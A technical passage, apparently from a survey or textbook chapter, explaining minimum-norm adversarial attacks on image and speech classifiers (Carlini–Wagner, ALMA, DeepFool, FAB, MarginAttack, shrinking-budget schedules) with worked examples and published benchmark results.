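An attack can avoid the conflict between the two requirements by dropping the budget and looking for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2019) points out that this problem has a simpler objective than a fixed-budget attack but a more complicated constraint, because the perturbation must now fool the classifier. Some methods replace that constraint with a penalty in the objective, and others approximate the classifier's curved boundary with a plane.

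### The penalty form

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that makes a network output a chosen class t. They found this too hard to solve exactly, so they minimised

c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

where the loss is low when the network gives class t a high probability. Their optimiser was L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of a function from successive gradients, in a version that respects the box. They repeated the optimisation for different values of c.

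In this formula c multiplies the size of the perturbation, so a large c keeps the perturbation small, and the largest c that still fools the classifier gives the closest fooling input. The paper refers instead to the minimum c, which would be correct if c multiplied the loss, as it does in most later attacks. From here on, c is again the penalty weight on the loss.

The method is exact if the loss is convex. For neural networks it is only approximate, but for every network and image that Szegedy and colleagues tried, it still found a barely visible change that fooled the network. On 64 photographs, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, or less than 2 on a 0-to-255 scale. On handwritten digits, distortions of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51%.

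### A loss that stops at the boundary

The best-known penalty attack is the ℓ2 attack of Carlini and Wagner. In its untargeted form it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(m(x + δ), −κ)

where m is the margin and κ ≥ 0 sets how confidently wrong the classifier should be. The original is targeted, and replaces m with the highest score of any other class minus the score of the target. With κ = 0, which is the usual setting, the loss stops falling as soon as the classifier is fooled, so only the size of the perturbation is left to reduce.

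In the running example the margin is 1 − 2δ and the minimal distance is 0.5. The attack minimises δ² + c · max(1 − 2δ, 0). For δ below 0.5, the slope of this sum is 2δ − 2c, which is zero at δ = c. The solution therefore follows c until c reaches 0.5, and then stays where it is:

| c | δ | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Without the cut-off at zero, δ would keep growing with c, and c = 5 would give a perturbation ten times as large as necessary. Setting κ = 0.2 moves the stopping point to a margin of −0.2, which the attack reaches at δ = 0.6.

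Squaring the size also changes how the solution depends on c. With plain δ, as in the penalty search described earlier, the solution jumps from 0 to 0.5 when c passes 0.5. With δ², it changes gradually, and each value of c below 0.5 gives the point that a fixed-budget attack would return at ε = c.

Carlini and Wagner tested seven losses on 1,000 digit images. With randomly chosen targets, the loss above succeeded every time, with an average ℓ2 distance of 3.47. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time but needed 4.35, and three losses built from the softmax probabilities succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time. (These figures are for one way of handling the box, the change of variables described below.)

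They argue that this is because small changes to a confidently classified image hardly affect the probabilities. For one such loss, the average gradient was 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest fooling input, about half a million times larger. A value of c large enough to move the image at the start is therefore far too large later in the run. The scores, by contrast, change almost linearly between the original and the fooling input, so one value of c can balance the two terms throughout.

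The choice of loss can determine whether an attack finds a fooling input. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks robust, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it made the scores roughly 100 times larger. The softmax probabilities of the other classes then often rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and so did the gradient of the cross-entropy. Their attack, which uses a loss based on the scores, fooled the distilled networks on every image, and L-BFGS also worked again with this loss. Fooling inputs had therefore existed all along, but the earlier attacks had failed to find them.

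To satisfy the box constraint, Carlini and Wagner write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimise w instead. They use Adam, a gradient method that adapts the step size for each variable. Adam can stop at a local minimum, so they suggest running it from several random points near the image.

### Searching for the penalty weight

The right value of c differs from input to input. For a linear model, let m be the starting margin and g the length of the margin's gradient. The attack minimises δ² + c(m − gδ) until the margin reaches zero, which gives δ = cg/2. Setting this equal to the minimal distance m/g gives the smallest weight that works:

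c = 2m/g²

In the running example, m = 1 and g = 2, so c = 0.5. An image with margin 4 and the same gradient needs c = 2. At c = 0.5, the attack would stop with a margin of 3. The required c also depends on the scale of the scores. If every score were 100 times larger, the first image would need only c = 0.005.

A very large c would work for every input in the linear model. Carlini and Wagner found that in a network, a large c makes the first steps follow the direction that lowers the loss fastest, regardless of distance, so the search ends at a fooling input further from the original. On their digit classifier, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but returned larger perturbations. In 70% of cases, the smallest working c gave a result within 5% of the best they found, and in 98% it was within 30%.

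They therefore search for the smallest working c separately for each input. Their experiments on the choice of loss used 20 steps of binary search with 10,000 Adam iterations each, or 200,000 iterations for one image and one target. Their ℓ0 attack uses the ℓ2 attack as a component. There, c starts at about 10⁻⁴ and doubles after every failure, and the search stops when c passes about 10¹⁰, so a search that never succeeds would run the ℓ2 attack 47 times.

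Software libraries use different settings under the same name:

- Carlini (2016), in *l0_attack.py*, the published code for the ℓ0 attack, starts at 0.001 and gives up at 2 million.
- *l2 attack*, a file in the code for EAD (a related attack for the ℓ1 norm), keeps a separate c for each image in a batch, with a ceiling of 10¹⁰.
- Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *carlini wagner* starts at 0.01 and by default allows five search steps of 1,000 iterations.
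- Torchattacks leaves out the search to save time, and by default runs 50 iterations at c = 1.

These differences can make an attack fail when it could have succeeded. At a fixed c = 1, the image that needs c = 2 ends with a perturbation of 1 and a margin of 2, although a perturbation of 2 would fool the classifier. Five search steps starting from c = 0.01 would reach only 100, even if c rose tenfold each time. Readers of a robustness report that names the Carlini–Wagner attack therefore also need the search settings.

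*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of another library, describes a search that stops when c exceeds its upper bound. Without a budget, an untargeted attack on images almost always has a solution, so a search that stops this way has most likely missed one.

The usual objection to the attack is that it is slow. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes it as powerful but often much slower than others, and mentions fixing c as a way to speed it up. Zhang and colleagues timed it on a batch of 200 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, with 200 iterations per run. The attack took 350 seconds with ten search steps and 100 seconds with three. DeepFool, which has no penalty weight, took 21 seconds.

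### Adjusting the weight during the run

ALMA, the augmented Lagrangian attack of Rony and colleagues, avoids the repeated runs by updating the weight, or multiplier, together with the perturbation at every iteration. They found the standard method's separate outer steps too slow for attacks, which typically take a few hundred iterations in total, and found it hard to decide when each minimisation should end.

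Each iteration begins by computing s, the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. From s, the multiplier μ and the penalty parameter ρ, the attack proposes a new multiplier:

μ̂ = μ + 2μρs + ρ²s²/2 if s ≥ 0, and μ̂ = μ/(1 − ρs)² if s < 0

The proposal μ̂ is higher than μ while the classifier is correct, equal to μ on the boundary, and lower once the classifier is wrong. The attack smooths the change by setting μ to αμ + (1 − α)μ̂, takes a gradient step on the perturbation with the new μ, and clips the result to the box. With μ = ρ = 1 and α = 0.9, a scaled margin of 0.5 gives a proposal of 2.125 and raises μ to about 1.11. A scaled margin of −0.5 gives a proposal of 0.44 and lowers μ to about 0.94.

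In the running example, where the margin is 1 − 2δ without scaling and the size is δ², the process settles at μ = 0.5, when the two forces on the perturbation balance at the boundary. This is the smallest c that works in the Carlini–Wagner attack, and this method finds it in a single run.

Smoothing also reduced the ℓ2 norm of the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71 (with α = 0.9) in the digit run mentioned earlier, which Rony and colleagues use as an illustration. The run covers one image and one network, so it doesn't measure how much smoothing helps in general.

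The penalty parameter ρ changes less often. Every 10 iterations, the attack multiplies ρ by 1.2 if it hasn't yet found a fooling input and the scaled margin has fallen by less than 5% over those iterations. A larger ρ makes μ rise faster, which helps to find a first fooling input but tends to make the final perturbation larger. Once the attack has found a fooling input, ρ stays fixed and the step size shrinks gradually to a hundredth of its starting value.

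The comparison below uses the ℓ2 norm and averages over four classifiers for MNIST (digits) and three each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (photographs). FAB is a plane-based attack explained below. Auto-PGD is a fixed-budget attack, and Rony and colleagues ran it repeatedly in a binary search over the budget.

| Attack | Success, MNIST | Median size, MNIST | Median size, CIFAR-10 | Median size, ImageNet | Forward / backward passes, CIFAR-10 |
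|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 1,000 iterations | 40.19% | undefined | 0.40 | 0.57 | 7,976 / 7,974 |
| FAB, 1,000 iterations | 96.28% | 1.77 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 2,001 / 10,000 |
| Auto-PGD with binary search | 99.98% | 2.52 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 5,345 / 5,321 |
| ALMA, 1,000 iterations | 100% | 1.61 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

The 40% is a geometric mean over four digit classifiers, and the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on only 3% of images for one of them. That alone would pull the mean down to about 40%, even if the attack succeeded on almost every image for the other three. ALMA fooled that classifier on every image, so in nearly all the failures, the Carlini–Wagner attack missed a solution that existed. Running ten times as many iterations per search step didn't help.

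ALMA did less well in the ℓ1 norm. On ImageNet its median perturbation size was 12.10, against 8.88 for FAB, though FAB succeeded on only 89% of images and ALMA on all of them. But ALMA needs no projection designed for a particular norm, so it also works with measures of visible difference such as CIEDE2000, a formula for how far apart two colours look.

Primal-dual methods adjust the weight by a simpler rule. They lower the sum of the perturbation's size and λ times the margin by gradient steps on δ, and after each step they raise λ in proportion to the margin, or lower it if the margin is negative. In the running example with squared size and suitable step sizes, the updates are

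δ ← δ − 0.25(2δ − 2λ), then λ ← max(0, λ + 0.25(1 − 2δ))

Starting from zero, δ takes the values 0, 0.125, 0.281, 0.414 and 0.502, so the classifier is wrong after five steps. The perturbation then overshoots to about 0.556 before both δ and λ settle at 0.5.

Primal-Dual Proximal Gradient Descent (PDPGD) uses this idea for the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Some of these norms have kinks or jumps where an ordinary gradient step works badly. PDPGD therefore handles the norm in a separate proximal step, which finds the point that best balances a small norm against closeness to the result of the gradient step. For ℓ1, this step moves every entry of δ toward zero by the same fixed amount, and entries smaller than that amount become zero. For ℓ0, it sets entries below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. PDGD, a simpler version without the proximal step, works for ℓ2.

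### Replacing the boundary with a plane

Methods in the other group need no penalty weight. At each step they linearise the margin, which approximates the boundary by a plane, and use the formula for the distance to a plane.

DeepFool, described earlier, stops at the first input that fools the classifier. In the ℓ2 norm, each step has length m/g. With several classes, there is one plane for each wrong class, and the attack moves to the nearest one.

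This is exact for the linear example, where the first step is 0.5. For the curved margin 1 − δ − 10δ² from the discussion of sequential quadratic programming, the minimal distance is about 0.27. The slope at the start is 1, so the first step goes to δ = 1, where the margin is −10. The classifier is wrong there, so DeepFool stops with a perturbation almost four times the minimal distance. Repeated linearisation from δ = 1 would give 0.524, 0.326, 0.274 and 0.270.

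Carlini and Wagner's results are consistent with this. For untargeted attacks, or attacks on the easiest target class, DeepFool's average ℓ2 distance was 2.11 on digits, 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet. The averages for their own attack were 1.36, 0.17 and 0.32.

FAB, the attack by Croce and Hein, continues after it has fooled the classifier. At each iteration, it projects both the current point and the original image onto the part of the plane inside the box. It then moves to a weighted average of the two projections, which pulls the search towards the fooling inputs nearest to the original. Whenever the new point fools the classifier, the attack also steps back towards the original image.

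When the plane does not meet the box, FAB goes to the corner nearest the plane. Every pixel that affects the linearised margin moves as far as it can in the direction that lowers the margin. Suppose the margin is 1 and the absolute values of the gradient's entries sum to 0.5. Lowering the linearised margin to zero would take a change of at least 2 in some pixel, but the box is only 1 wide. The true boundary may still pass through the box, because the gradient can be steeper elsewhere. If the plane misses the box at one step, that doesn't show that the classifier can't be fooled, and the attack can linearise again from a new point.

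FAB computes the gradient of every class's score, so the number of backward passes per iteration grows with the number of classes. The table above shows ten for CIFAR-10 because it has ten classes. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Rony and colleagues used a targeted version, as Croce and Hein had done.

MarginAttack, by Zhang and colleagues, uses separate moves to reach the boundary and to get closer to the original image. The restoration move goes towards the nearest point on the plane that approximates the boundary, as in DeepFool. The projection move then reduces the distance to the original. In the version that works best for ℓ2, it does so while changing the margin as little as possible. For ℓ∞, they prefer a version that fixes how much the distance shrinks.

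A two-pixel example shows why the projection move helps. Let u and v be the changes in the first and second pixels, and let the margin be 1 − 2u, so that v has no effect on it. The point (u, v) = (0.5, 0.4) is on the boundary, at distance 0.64 from the original. A restoration move leaves it there because the margin is already zero. A projection move that halves v leads to (0.5, 0.2), at distance 0.54, and another leads to (0.5, 0.1), at distance 0.51.

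Zhang and colleagues prove that the moves converge to a closest point on the boundary, but only if the search enters a region around that point where the gradient does not vanish, the boundary does not bend more sharply than the ball it touches, and the projection steps shrink at a suitable rate. Because this result is local, the attack could still converge to 0.5 in the one-kink example from the previous section, although a fooling input lies only 0.25 away in the opposite direction. Random starting points reduce this risk but do not remove it.

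They compared the attacks by the share of digit images fooled within each ℓ2 distance:

| Attack | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 17.4% | 44.9% | 69.9% | 84.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 10 search steps | 24.9% | 63.2% | 86.0% | 95.4% |
| MarginAttack | 25.7% | 66.3% | 88.4% | 97.1% |

At a budget of 1.41, DeepFool failed on 55% of the images and MarginAttack failed on 34%. MarginAttack had ten random starts in this test, which may explain part of its small lead over the Carlini–Wagner attack. On ImageNet, with only one random start, MarginAttack still succeeded on 89.4% of images at the largest distance tested, compared with 85.6% for the Carlini–Wagner attack with five search steps.

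MarginAttack does not fix a budget, but it did nearly as well as the best fixed-budget attack in a test with a set budget. In a public challenge to fool a robustly trained digit classifier within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, it succeeded on 11.16% of images, compared with 11.21% for the best fixed-budget attack and 10.38% for projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy.

### Making sure that the result fools the classifier

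Penalty methods can return a point that violates the original constraints, and that can happen here too. In the running example, any c below 0.5 gives a point that doesn't fool the classifier. A point on the linearised boundary may also be on the correct side of the true boundary.

Most attacks deal with this by checking every point they visit. ALMA returns the smallest perturbation among the iterates that fooled the classifier, so its result is valid if any iterate did. MarginAttack ends with a series of restoration moves, 20 in most of the experiments, that aim for a slightly negative margin. These moves also bring the point back into the box, since the projection moves ignore the box constraint. They do this by holding any pixel that would leave the box at its limit and recomputing the change in the other pixels.

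These checks show that the returned point fools the classifier, but not that it is the closest such point. Liang and colleagues tested the version of FAB in AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks, on 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 85 from a subset of ImageNet. The number of iterations FAB needed to reach its best result varied widely between images, and the default limit often stopped the search too early. Even the experiment's limits of 500 and 1,000 iterations were sometimes too low.

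Their alternative uses PyGRANSO, the constrained solver described earlier. An image has thousands of box constraints, which would slow each step, so they combine them into one constraint on the total violation. If a run stops at its iteration limit, the solver's measures of constraint violation and stationarity show whether more iterations might help. This method was faster than FAB on average, except in the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10.

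### Which of these methods remain in use

The comparisons above date from 2016 to 2023. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built combinations of minimum-norm attacks by repeatedly adding whichever attack gave the largest improvement per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. Their pool of seven methods includes ALMA, PDPGD and PDGD but not the Carlini–Wagner attack, DeepFool, FAB or MarginAttack, so the study doesn't directly measure how those four would do today.

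The selection differs by norm. With 12,000 queries per image, the methods from this section received these shares:

| Norm | ALMA | PDGD or PDPGD | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | not applicable | 3,200 | 8,800 |
| ℓ1 | 0 | 2,700 | 9,300 |
| ℓ2 | 3,000 | 6,100 | 2,900 |
| ℓ∞ | not applicable | 3,500 | 8,500 |

Methods that adjust the weight during the run therefore receive about three quarters of the queries in ℓ2. In the other norms, most queries go to attacks that adjust the budget during the run or are designed to change few pixels. ALMA is not in the ℓ1 combination, which is consistent with its weaker ℓ1 results in 2021. FAB remains in use as part of AutoAttack, which Scionis and colleagues still treat as the baseline to outperform.

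## Starting with a large budget and shrinking it

An attack can also keep a hard budget but start with one so large that fooling the classifier is easy. It then shrinks the budget in stages, starting each stage from the previous stage's solution. Solving a series of gradually changed problems is a form of continuation, and starting from an earlier solution is called a warm start.

### The basic procedure

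1. Choose a large budget and run a fixed-budget attack.
2. If the attack succeeds, save the perturbation and cut the budget, for example by 20%.
3. Project the perturbation onto the smaller budget and resume the attack from there.
4. Stop at the first budget where the attack finds no fooling input, and return the last perturbation saved.

Every perturbation that fits within a small budget also fits within a larger one, so as the budget shrinks, the problem changes from solvable to infeasible only once, at d*. Each success at a smaller budget gives a tighter upper bound on d*.

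In the running example, the margin is 1 − 2δ and d* is 0.5. Starting from a budget of 2 and cutting by 20% each time, the attack succeeds at 2, 1.6, 1.28, 1.024, 0.819, 0.655 and 0.524. At 0.419 the margin cannot fall below 0.161, so the attack fails and the procedure returns 0.524, about 5% above d*. If every stage finds a solution whenever one exists, and each budget is r times the previous one, the result is always below d*/r. Smaller cuts give a closer answer but need more stages:

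| Each budget as a share of the previous one | Successful stages | Last success | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14 | 0.508 | 0.458 |
| 80% | 7 | 0.524 | 0.419 |
| 60% | 3 | 0.72 | 0.432 |

An attack that stops as soon as the classifier is wrong may return a perturbation much smaller than the budget, and the next budget can be cut from that size instead. With steps of 0.3, the first stage would stop at 0.6, so the next budget would be 0.48 instead of 1.6. This skips several stages but makes the result worse in this example, because 0.48 is too small and the procedure returns 0.6.

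Bisection over the budget usually needs fewer stages than a shrinking schedule to reach the same precision. But it may try many budgets that are too small, and each time the attack runs to its iteration limit without succeeding. A shrinking schedule that stops at the first failure has only one such run.

The two-pixel example from the previous section shows how many steps a warm start can save. The changes to the pixels are u and v, and the margin is 1 − 2u, so v increases the size of the perturbation without changing the margin. Suppose a stage ends on the boundary at (0.5, 0.8), which has an ℓ2 size of 0.943. Cutting the budget by 20% lowers it to 0.755, and projection scales the point down to (0.4, 0.64), where the margin is 0.2. If the attack raises u by 0.02 per step and projects after each step, it reaches the boundary again in 8 steps, compared with 25 if it started from the original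 image.

The projections also improve the perturbation. Each one shrinks both pixels while the gradient step restores only u, so v falls from 0.64 to about 0.56 over the 8 steps.

More generally, if the margin changes linearly between the original input and a boundary point, scaling the perturbation down by 20% restores only 20% of the original margin. Carlini and Wagner observed near-linear scores, which suggests that networks often behave roughly this way.

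### Shrinking a pixel limit or a set of pixels

Carlini and Wagner use a shrinking schedule for the ℓ∞ norm because minimising the norm directly works badly. If the largest entry of δ is 0.5 and another is just below 0.5, the norm's gradient reduces only the largest. Meanwhile, the loss may increase the other entry until it becomes the largest, and the search alternates between two poor solutions.

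Their attack replaces the norm with a penalty on every entry that exceeds a threshold τ:

c · loss(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(0, |δᵢ| − τ)

The attack now penalizes all entries above a threshold τ at once. The threshold starts at 1, the full range of a pixel. Entries can exceed τ during a stage, but if every entry is below τ at the end, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and runs another stage. Otherwise it stops. The attack finds c by the doubling search described earlier.

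With warm starts, this takes about as long as the same paper's ℓ2 attack from a single starting point. For randomly chosen targets, the average ℓ∞ size of the perturbation was 0.16 on digits and 0.013 on CIFAR-10. Shrinking the budget from 1 to 0.013 by 10% at a time takes about 41 steps.

They compared it with the iterative gradient sign method, a fixed-budget attack, which they ran at different budgets to find the smallest that worked. The fixed-budget attack's averages were 0.19 and 0.014, slightly worse than the shrinking schedule's. For the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, the schedule did worse, with 0.0092 against 0.0078, and it was about ten times slower. The schedule solved the oscillation problem, but the results don't show a large advantage over repeated fixed-budget attacks.

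Their ℓ0 attack shrinks the set of pixels that may change. It first runs the ℓ2 attack with every pixel free to change. It then estimates how much each pixel contributes to fooling the classifier by multiplying the pixel's change by the gradient of the loss at the fooling input. It fixes the pixel that contributes least at its original value and runs the ℓ2 attack again on the rest. It stops when the ℓ2 attack fails. Choosing the pixel with the smallest change instead is simpler but leaves 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

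Removing one pixel usually barely changes the solution, so each run starts from the previous run's solution and needs far fewer iterations. This and other optimisations made the ℓ0 attack about as fast as the ℓ2 attack on digits and CIFAR-10, though it was much slower on ImageNet. For random targets, the ℓ0 attack changed an average of 16 pixels on digits and 13 on CIFAR-10. JSMA, an earlier attack that starts with no changed pixels and adds them, needed at least 45 on digits and 58 on CIFAR-10.

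Carlini and Wagner describe the final set of pixels as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)". Suppose raising pixel A by 1 fools the classifier, and so does raising pixels B and C by 0.6 each, but neither B nor C is enough alone. The ℓ2 attack changes B and C, because that change has length 0.85 instead of 1. Since A is unchanged, the ℓ0 attack removes it first. It ends with two pixels and can't drop either, although A alone would have been enough.

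### Quieter and quieter speech attacks

The speech attack of Carlini and Wagner measures a perturbation by its loudest sample, which is again an ℓ∞ norm, and direct minimisation oscillates here too. They instead solve

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · loss(x + δ, t) subject to loudness(δ) ≤ τ

where t is the target phrase. Once this gives a solution, they lower τ and resume, until they find no further solution.

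The 100% success rate and mean distortion of −31 decibels reported earlier come from 10 target phrases on each of 100 recordings. At −31 decibels, the perturbation's loudest sample is about 3% of the recording's. 95% of the distortions lay between −45 and −15 decibels. Generating one example took about an hour on a single graphics card, but running ten at once cut this to a few minutes each.

Carlini and Wagner used a second warm start to make the perturbations quieter. They noted which character the network assigned to each frame of the audio in the first solution, and held that assignment fixed. This let them switch to a loss that stops falling once the assigned character has the highest score, as in their image attack. Starting from the first solution, they lowered the mean distortion to −38 decibels, less than half the previous amplitude. The new perturbations are reliable only if the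 system picks the most likely character frame by frame. Against a decoder that compares whole phrases, they often come close to the target without matching it exactly.

*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact schedule for a similar attack on Lingvo, a newer speech recogniser. The bound on the change to each audio sample starts at 2,000, where a 16-bit sample can reach 32,768. Every 10 steps, the attack checks whether the transcription matches the target. If it does, the new bound is 0.8 times the current bound or the size of the current perturbation, whichever is smaller. Multiplying by 0.8 lowers the bound by about 1.9 decibels. After 10 successes the bound is at most 215, and after 20 it is at most 23.

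If the transcription doesn't match, the bound stays the same and the attack continues. The 1,000-step limit applies to the whole run, so a stage that needs more steps can take them.

Qin and colleagues start a second stage from this result, which drops the bound and tries to hide the perturbation under louder sounds at nearby frequencies. They found a small perturbation much easier to hide this way than a large one, so shrinking it first made the second stage practical. All 1,000 examples still produced the target phrase. In a listening test, people reported noise in 23% of these recordings, compared with 66% for the 2018 attack and 19% for unaltered speech.

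#### Enlarging the bound again for room echoes

A small disturbance can undo an attack that stops at the smallest workable budget. In the running example, the margin at a budget of 0.524 is −0.049, so any effect that raises it by 0.05 makes the classifier correct again. Echoes can do this when the sound is played in a room.

Qin and colleagues therefore shrink the bound first and then enlarge it. For 2,000 steps, the attack lowers the bound whenever the recording produces the target phrase in one randomly chosen simulated room. It then raises the bound by 300 or 400 and runs for another 4,000 steps with the bound fixed, counting a success only if the recording produces the target phrase in all ten randomly chosen rooms.

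In simulated rooms that the attack had not used, 62.96% of attempts succeeded with the increase of 300 and only slightly more, 64.64%, with the increase of 400. Both the 2018 attack and the hidden perturbations described above had a success rate of 0%. Neither accounted for echoes, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the larger bound. Listeners reported noise in all of the recordings with these louder perturbations, but in only 6% of the clean ones.

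These rooms were simulated, and Qin and colleagues say their examples do not fully work over the air. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) reports a test with a real loudspeaker and a laptop microphone, with an exact match in 40% of playbacks in the best setting and none in two others. Each figure comes from playing one recording ten times.

#### Recent speech attacks

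Researchers still test speech recognisers with the Carlini–Wagner attack. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) ran it on four kinds of recogniser, including Whisper. They then used its results as the starting point for a second attack that hides the perturbation, as Qin and colleagues had done. Pizarro and colleagues state the Carlini–Wagner attack with a fixed bound on the perturbation's loudest sample and do not describe a shrinking schedule.

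Pizarro and colleagues also found that a change in numerical precision can make an attack fail. Against one recogniser running in 32-bit arithmetic, all 100 perturbed recordings produced the target phrase. When the same recogniser ran in 16-bit arithmetic, 28 of the recordings failed in one format and 83 in another. They attribute this to perturbations that depend on the spacing of numbers in a particular format. Fooling inputs very close to the decision boundary would be fragile in the same way.

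*Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) keeps the budget constant instead. Its attack on systems that remove noise from speech starts with no perturbation and runs for 150 steps, projecting onto a fixed ℓ2 radius.

### Starting from an image of the target class

The attacks described so far compute gradients, which requires access to the network. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who can only submit images and see the scores of the top few classes, or just the top one. A targeted attack can't usefully start from the original image in this setting, because the target class isn't in the visible list and the attacker can't tell whether a small change has raised its score.

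Their attack starts from an image that already belongs to the target class. It clips this image into a large ℓ∞ box around the original and then alternates between two moves:

- It shrinks the box, which makes the image look more like the original.
- It changes the image within the box to raise the score of the target class, which has to stay in the visible list throughout.

To estimate the gradient, the attack adds small random noise to the image, subtracts the same noise, and compares the target's score in the two cases. It repeats this with different noise and averages the results.

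In the ImageNet experiment, the box started at 0.5 and shrank by 0.001 at a time towards a final budget of 0.05. If the target class drops out of the visible list, the attack first tries a smaller gradient step. If even the smallest allowed step fails, it restores the previous box and halves the size of the next cut.

Backtracking gives a closer answer than stopping at the first failure. In the running example, after failing at 0.419, the attack would return to 0.524 and try 0.472, 0.498 and 0.511, and only the last would succeed. Halving the gap further would bring the budget as close to 0.5 as desired.

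The experiment used 1,000 images with random target classes, and the attacker saw only the top class and its score. The attack succeeded on 93.6% of the images, with a median of 49,624 queries. The long schedule accounts for many of those queries. Shrinking the budget from 0.5 to 0.05 takes 450 cuts, so an uninterrupted run with one 50-query gradient estimate per cut would need about 22,500 queries.

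When the attacker could see every score, Ilyas and colleagues started from the original image and used the final budget throughout. This attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images with a median of 11,550 queries. The shrinking schedule is therefore a way to cope with missing scores, and here it was slower and less successful than a direct attack that used all of them.

In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the predicted class, without a score. Ilyas and colleagues adapt their method to this case by adding random noise to the image many times and measuring how often the classifier still predicts the target class. This frequency replaces the missing score, but the median number of queries rose to 2.7 million, and the attack succeeded on 90 of 100 images.

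Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack, from the same period, also starts from an image of the target class. It alternates between steps along the decision boundary and steps towards the original image. It has no explicit budget, but the distance to the original falls during the run and acts as a shrinking budget.

These methods must start from an input that already fools the classifier, and random noise doesn't always do that. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) report that a later boundary-following attack crashed because its random noise failed to change the predicted class. They started it from photographs in another dataset instead.

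### Shrinking to a budget chosen in advance

A shrinking schedule can also strengthen a fixed-budget attack. The aim here is to find the highest loss at a given ε, so the schedule stops at ε even if the attack could succeed with a smaller budget. Only perturbations from the last stage count, because earlier ones may exceed ε.

Croce and Hein shrink the budget in ℓ1 attacks with Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. Their multi-ε version spends 30% of its iterations at a budget of 3ε, 30% at 2ε and the last 40% at ε. Each time the budget shrinks, it projects the previous result onto the set of points that satisfy both the new budget and the box constraint.

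Their reason is the shape of the ℓ1 ball. With an ℓ1 budget of 12 on CIFAR-10, an attack that changes only the pixels with the largest weights, as in the linear model, can change just a few dozen of an image's 3,072 values. Such perturbations lie on the corners, edges and other low-dimensional faces of the ball, and a search that stays inside the ball may need many iterations to find the right one. In a larger ball, the same perturbations are in the interior, where the search can move in every direction.

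Projection then concentrates the perturbation on the most useful pixels. Suppose the first phase changes four pixels by 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 1.8. If the box constraint has no effect, projecting onto an ℓ1 budget of 0.9 subtracts 0.3 from each change and sets negative results to zero. This leaves 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0, so only the two pixels with the largest changes remain perturbed.

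Croce and Hein compared the multi-ε version with the same attack at a constant budget, using 100 iterations, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and two robustly trained classifiers. In their plots, the multi-ε version reached a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy. It overtook the other attacks after a few steps in the last phase.

On the same two classifiers, robust accuracy was 61.3% and 27.1% under the multi-ε attack, compared with 66.6% and 32.3% under SLIDE, an earlier projected gradient attack with fixed settings. But the multi-ε attack also uses an exact projection and adjusts both its step size and the number of pixels it changes per step, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the shrinking budget.

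*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) uses a similar schedule for the ℓ∞ norm. A segmentation model assigns a class, such as "road" or "sky", to every pixel, and the attack tries to change as many of these decisions as possible, often more than 100,000 at once. Attacks with a constant budget sometimes got stuck, but a large enough budget reduced accuracy to zero. This suggested that the gradients were still useful and that the small budget was causing the problem.

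Their schedule uses 2ε, 1.5ε and ε, with the same 30:30:40 split. On a robustly trained model, they compared 300 iterations of this schedule with 300 iterations at a constant budget and with three random starts of 100 iterations each. The shrinking budget did best in almost every case, across different losses and at budgets of 8/255 and 12/255, with large gains at 12/255. Because all three methods used 300 iterations in total, this is a fairer test of the schedule than the comparison with SLIDE, although it covers only one model.

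Arya and colleagues tested the idea on point clouds, which represent a three-dimensional object as a set of points. In Arya, Naderi and Kasaei (2021), *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications*, the attacker adds a limited number of points, each within a distance ε of an original point. The variable-boundary version starts with a limit of 2ε and gradually lowers it to ε over 500 steps. At ε = 0.05, it fooled the classifier PointNet at these rates:

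| Attack | 25 added points | 100 added points | 400 added points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant budget and step size | 32.6% | 67.0% | 86.4% |
| Shrinking budget | 34.2% | 69.8% | 87.5% |
| Shrinking step size | 36.5% | 77.6% | 93.9% |
| Both | 37.4% | 76.4% | 94.5% |

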